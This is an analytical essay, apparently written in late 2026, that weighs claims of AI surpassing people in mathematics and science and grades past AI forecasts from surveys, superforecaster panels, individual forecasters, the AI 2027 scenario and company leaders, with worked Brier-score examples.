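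The closest existing exercise to a fair test of AI on research mathematics is First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems from leading specialists who had already solved them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten in February 2026. Outsiders chose the problems, which removes one source of selection bias, but ten problems are too few to measure a model's success rate precisely. A model that solves half of such problems on average would usually solve between 3 and 7 of the ten.

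Barnett's forecast has a year left and looks more likely now than when he made it. AI has proved claims in several branches of mathematics that no person could prove. The evidence still lacks a measured AI success rate on an unselected set of statements, and a human rate to compare it with.

### People still chose the questions

People posed all the famous problems in this record. Erdős and Riemann wrote theirs down long before computers could attempt them, Bloom decided which Erdős problems deserved attention, and OpenAI gave its model a list of 4,000 problems. Within a long proof, however, a model has to invent intermediate claims and choose which to pursue, and it must have done this extremely well in the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs.

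Choosing a question for a whole field is harder to score. A good question is one whose answer other mathematicians turn out to need. That may take decades to become clear, so a verifier can't reward good questions during training. A small piece of evidence comes from another field, where METR found that its staff had no use for any of the AI tests that models designed. On present evidence, AI surpasses people at proving some stated claims, but there is no comparable evidence that it surpasses them at choosing questions.

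### Facts that need an experiment

In natural science, someone has to do an experiment to answer even a well-chosen question. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen responded that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times.

Both accounts could be true. A model might notice something important in data that a group had collected over four years. That would be a useful contribution but not a discovery from scratch, and humans would still have done the laboratory work that made it possible. To divide the credit, someone would need to compare what the group already believed with what it told Claude and what Claude added. Until then, the enzyme system is evidence that AI can help biologists, but not that it can outdo them.

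The best controlled laboratory evidence concerns only whether AI helps beginners. In a randomized trial published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted a sequence of laboratory tasks, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some without. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without it, and the difference was not significant.

If the groups were about equal in size, that is 4 people against 5. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have missed the effect about seven times in ten. The models are also more than a year old. Still, the trial shows that access to a model that could answer difficult science questions did not turn most novices into competent experimenters. It isn't evidence about discovery, because the novices were following procedures that experts already knew.

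In a fair test of discovery, a model and a group of specialists would each write down a set of hypotheses, and a laboratory that didn't know who had proposed which would then test them all. AI's success with theorems should be expected to reach these sciences slowly, mainly because experiments are slow. Neither the enzyme claim nor the novice trial suggests that AI has already surpassed scientists there.

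## How forecasters judged such claims, and how accurate they were

The deadline for Barnett's forecast is still a year away, but the deadlines for many narrower forecasts about AI have already passed. The most useful are those that people recorded in advance as numbers, because nobody can reinterpret them afterwards.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

In December 2024 the website AI Digest began collecting forecasts of where AI would stand a year later. Epoch AI compared the 421 entries with what happened. Entrants gave a best guess for each quantity, and some added a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value.

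| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Value at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using ordinary software) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
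| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | \$4.7 billion | \$16 billion | \$30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Entrants underestimated revenue the most. Many assumed it would double or triple. The starting figure they saw was also out of date, because it used OpenAI's revenue for August 2024. But even tripling the correct figure of about \$6.4 billion gives only \$19.2 billion.

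AI Digest found its entrants mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, so most already followed AI closely. About three in four said they had worked or studied in the field, usually for five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The group got test scores about right on the whole and underestimated revenue by nearly half, although critics would expect such a group to exaggerate progress. It overestimated public concern.

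This short-term success doesn't show that their longer-term expectations are right, and those could be off by decades. Entrants who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better on the benchmark questions than those who expected them later.

The close match on FrontierMath was also partly luck, because earlier and later forecasters erred in opposite directions and their errors largely cancelled out. OpenAI announced o3's much higher score while people were still entering forecasts. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 entrants before the announcement and 275 after.

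On SWE-bench Verified, the forecasters may have judged the models better than their 7-point miss suggests, because flawed tasks may explain part of it. Their median forecast of 88% was above the highest score that a model could fairly get, according to what OpenAI's later audit implies. In a review published before that audit, Epoch AI had doubted that flawed tasks were holding scores down.

Across all seven questions, about 77% of the 80% ranges contained the outcome, which is good calibration. But everyone forecast the same seven outcomes, so one surprise could make many people wrong at once, as it did on revenue. Only about 40% of respondents gave a usable range, and they may have been the more careful ones.

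AI Digest repeated the survey for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. The questions cover benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Nobody can score the answers until the year ends, but related measurements suggest that AI progress in 2026 has been at least as fast as well-informed people expected. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, predicted in Planned Obsolescence that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September, so the best score had risen by 13 of the predicted 15 points in about eight months.

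### A more cautious panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly questions a broader group, including AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events), which has tended to expect slower progress. In late 2025, the median expert thought the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of these problems within a few weeks of the survey closing.

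The forecasters did miss, but the miss is less dramatic than it sounds. A reader of FRI's article pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved 5. With so few problems, that result is consistent with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in all, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total that AI had solved. FRI's question is also decided by the best score on any set, so one model doing unusually well on one small set settles it. But bad luck is a less likely explanation because FRI had previously found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other tests, in mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

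Something similar happened with METR's time horizons. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, compared with 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

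The panel's experts seem to have expected the trend to continue for a few months and then largely stop. The median expert gave an even chance of an 8-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months means doubling every seven months, while going from 3.4 to 8 hours by 2030 means doubling about every three years. Medians from separate questions don't have to fit together, though, and growth could slow for the reasons that Ord and You gave. Superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on this question, with the 8-hour horizon arriving in 2028.

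### What a date for general AI refers to

The same FRI survey produced a widely quoted median forecast of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its definition of AGI is very demanding. A commercially available system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It would also have to cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

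A system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis and write most of the world's software would still not meet this standard if it were a mediocre negotiator or film editor. The median of 2050 is therefore compatible with Todd's and Barnett's forecasts, which concern the tasks best suited to reinforcement learning.

The date also assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. FRI asked how likely this was, and when it would happen if it did. The median expert gave it an 80% chance. The median date was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore only about 40% (half of 80%). It would reach 50% around 2057, if the probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065.

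Small changes in a question's wording can move forecast dates by decades. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading conferences or in leading journals, and used answers from 1,580 of them. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), they gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Since occupations are made up of tasks, the 56-year gap suggests that respondents weren't answering from one consistent view of the future.

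The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has met the same problem. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) cites a survey on human extinction in which the median estimate was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X". A comment on FRI's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that panelists had estimated which of three AI scenarios would match reality best, but FRI had reported their answers as the chance that each scenario would happen. FRI agreed to correct this.

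On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, the forecast dates for general AI moved later between 2025 and mid-2026 even though test scores rose. In late July 2026, its list of questions on AGI showed median forecasts of August 2028 for a "weakly general" system and October 2032 for the first general one. The second date may be later partly because the full definition includes a robot able to assemble a model car, and progress in mathematics and coding is weak evidence about when that will be possible.

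Forecast dates also move later simply because time passes. If a forecaster thinks general AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the median arrival date is about 6.6 years away. If general AI hasn't arrived 18 months later and the forecaster still thinks the chance is 10% a year, the median is again about 6.6 years away, so the date has moved 18 months later without any loss of confidence in AI. Rising scores should bring the date forward only if they rise faster than the forecaster expected. We can't tell from the Metaculus medians how much of the shift each explanation accounts for. The July figures also predate the results on Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis.

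### Cotra's 24 hours

Readers can learn more from individual forecasters who explain their revisions than from a group's median forecast. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was about 40. The trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours, and she added a little because growth seemed to have sped up.

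After METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 in February, she called this forecast much too conservative in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) and raised it to over 100 hours. She now thought a horizon that long more likely than not, though a month earlier she had given it only about a 1% chance, if her uncertainty in January followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Extrapolating the trend had given her a reasonable central guess but far too narrow a range.

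The two forecasts may never be settled, because METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. They also differ slightly, since in January she forecast the figure METR would report, and in the revision she guessed what the horizon would be if METR could measure it.

Cotra also made ten forecasts about specific tasks, with a task she thought about 80% likely by the end of 2026 and one she thought about 20% likely in each of five fields. She checked them on 13 August for Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models:

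| Field | 80% likely | Status in August | 20% likely | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at a new strategy game | Not done |
| Organising | Plan a child's birthday party | Unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | Not done |
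| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent one | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Disputed |

If her probabilities were right, about five of the ten should come true by the end of the year. By mid-August, two had clearly come true and two more arguably had. She estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

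Mathematics was furthest ahead of expectations. The best AI systems failed the hardest problem at the 2025 olympiad, but several got full marks in 2026. People disagreed about whether AI could write the journal paper. It had settled more than a dozen open questions with formally checked proofs, but some doubted that it could explain the results well enough. Event planning, where the result can't be checked until the event takes place, was roughly on schedule at best. One would expect this pattern if verifiers drive progress, but it comes from one person's expectations in five fields. Cotra also notes that tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI.

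### Greenblatt doubles the odds

In March 2026 Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that his probability of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 had almost doubled, from around 15% to a bit below 30%. In a footnote he gave 30% to "parity", the point at which firing everyone in AI research would hurt a company less than going back to the AI of 2020. He gave perhaps 26% to full automation, where firing everyone would slow progress by only about 5%.

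Raising his forecast from 15% to 26% doubled the odds, from about 0.18 to 0.35. In Bayesian terms, he treated what he had seen as about twice as likely if automation arrives by 2028 as if it doesn't. That is a modest update, given that he had just found models far better at easily checked software tasks than he had expected. He had reasons to be cautious, because the models' judgement was improving slowly and little AI research is as easy to check as those tasks. He also warned that his numbers were unstable and had moved towards later dates in the previous week.

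In November METR reported on how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to AI research. Zvi notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

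Several forecasters moved their dates earlier in response. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi argues that many of them should have done so months before, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this pace all along. He also thinks some are overreacting. He puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 at not far under 50%.

Naam drew the opposite conclusion the same month from data on AI use inside OpenAI. From June to October, the length of the real research tasks that models there completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend or AI 2027 would imply. Both findings can be true, because METR measured how fast models' general abilities improve, including those of models Anthropic hasn't released, while Naam looked at how much unsupervised work models complete in a messy setting. A forecaster who expects AI research to be automated soon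 has to believe that the amount of unsupervised work models complete will catch up with their general abilities.

### AI 2027 at about three-quarters speed

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI takes over coding at the leading company in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent within the year. The scenario includes many numbers so that people can check it. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress during 2025 was roughly 65% as fast as predicted.

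Progress varied widely across the measures behind that single figure. The authors had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about \$20 billion, slightly above the scenario's \$18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in the authors' model, but at only 66% of the pace in their published graph. The two percentages differ because the graph contained an error.

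The average also depends on the weighting. The authors weighted each category equally because 7 of their 15 predictions were about computing power. Weighting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

In August 2026 the group graded itself again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and put the pace at 70% to 90%. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, used 75% as his working figure. Progress probably did speed up, but part of the improvement comes from removing the benchmark predictions from mid-2025, including the bad miss on SWE-bench Verified.

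The group calculates that AI would reach the "automated coder" milestone in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%. At this milestone, the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible. That makes sense for studying the technology, but it also means that a late arrival won't count against the forecasts if a government or a company slows development.

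FutureSearch notes that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their forecast dates for AGI later during 2025, then earlier again in early 2026 after rapid progress at Anthropic.

### What company leaders said

Company leaders seldom give probabilities or define their terms, so judging their forecasts depends on the exact wording. Jessica Taylor collected many of these forecasts in *2025 in AI predictions*. In the best known, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that in 3 to 6 months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code".

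Taylor judged the claim false when it fell due in September 2025. The claim didn't specify whose code it covered. If it covered code in general, it was still false well into 2026. In an open survey, web developers reported that AI wrote 56% of their code, up from 28% in 2025, and beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* (2026) warns that keen users of AI were more likely to respond. If one enthusiastic company is enough, the claim came true late. In April 2026, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests at the firm that He and colleagues studied, and in May it wrote over 80% of Anthropic's merged code.

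That delay fits a rule of thumb from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that what AI company leaders expected within six months usually happened within 6 to 18 months. On the narrow reading, Amodei's six-month prediction took about 13 months to come true.

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said in 2025 that AI-based "world-class mathematicians" would likely emerge "in the next one year", and world-class programmers within one or two. AI met the first forecast by autumn 2026, close to his deadline or a few months after it, if a world-class mathematician is someone who proves theorems that the best people couldn't. It hasn't met the forecast if the term also includes choosing fruitful problems and explaining the answers so that others can build on them. AI was world-class at contest programming by September 2025, when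 OpenAI's models beat every team at the ICPC finals. There is no comparable evidence that AI can do a senior engineer's job.

In 2024, Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, a forecast Taylor rates as mostly false. In 2025, he said that an AI "smarter than any human at anything" might come that year, and if not, "next year for sure". That gives him until the end of 2026, but the best agents still make mistakes on office tasks that take people under two hours.

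At least one company's forecast was too cautious. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. Its model's Navier–Stokes proof, in September 2026, was a bigger discovery than the company had forecast for that year.

### Scoring a vague claim

A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability $f$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

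$$B = (f - o)^2$$

Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. To use it on a phrase such as Todd's "quite likely", an assessor has to turn the words into a number, preferably before knowing the outcome. Because readers will disagree about the number, it is best to try several:

| Reading of "quite likely" | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.12 | 0.42 |
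| 75% | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 85% | 0.02 | 0.72 |

The probability assigned to a vague forecast affects its score less than the decision about whether the event happened. An assessor who requires a 50% success rate on several-hour tasks will say the coding agents Todd forecast have arrived, while one who requires 90% will say they haven't yet. If his forecast is read as a 75% probability, the first assessor gives him a score of 0.06 and the second gives him 0.56. A vague forecast should therefore get a range of scores, with the standard for success stated beside each one.

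Barnett gave his forecast as a probability, 3 in 5, so it can be scored directly. If AI passes his theorem test by the end of 2027, his Brier score will be 0.16, and if it doesn't, 0.36. Neither result would show whether 60% was the right probability. If AI passes, someone who had said 90% would get a better score, 0.01, even if 90% was reckless given the evidence at the time.

In a forecast on almost the same subject, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. It didn't happen, so he scored 0.36. About eight months after his deadline, an OpenAI model was announced as having solved one. His probability for 2025 may still have been much too high, but he was evidently right to take the possibility seriously when most people would have dismissed it.

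Checking whether a forecaster's 60% predictions come true 60% of the time requires many forecasts. Out of 100 independent predictions at 60%, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would usually see between 50 and 70 come true. It would take roughly 400 to show that this forecaster does better than someone who always says 50%.

AI Digest's survey shows how little a few outcomes can establish. Entrants also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models during 2025. Their median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average, 0.26, is slightly worse than the score for answering 50% each time, but only because of the large miss on weapons. Nobody could score a fourth question, on persuasion, because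 OpenAI dropped the category.

### Forecasts that people remember

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI, eleven in all. By September, five had been settled, and the only one that had come true was that AI would reach gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad. The four misses include Amodei's prediction about code and Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human. The predictions in Taylor's larger collection also tend to be overestimates, and she warns that people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to be optimists.

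Selection alone can produce a record like this. Suppose 100 people forecast a benchmark score, and their errors average zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. The five highest forecasts, which are the most likely to be quoted, will still be about 20 points too high on average. Someone who collects only those will wrongly conclude that forecasters in general exaggerate.

Picking out the winners afterwards misleads in the other direction, because with 421 entrants in a survey of 11 questions, some will finish near the top by luck. A high rank is better evidence of skill for someone like Cotra, who has also published her reasoning and her wrong forecasts, than for someone with one good year and no other record.

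How accurate a forecaster looks also depends on the period graded. The same person can seem to have overestimated progress if the record stops in December 2025, but underestimated it if the record runs to the following autumn. Todd concluded in October 2026 that almost everyone, himself included, had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months, superforecasters and the public most of all. *AI 2027* and the entrants in AI Digest's survey look better calibrated or too optimistic, but their graded forecasts were mostly about 2025, and much of what surprised people in mathematics and long software projects came in 2026.
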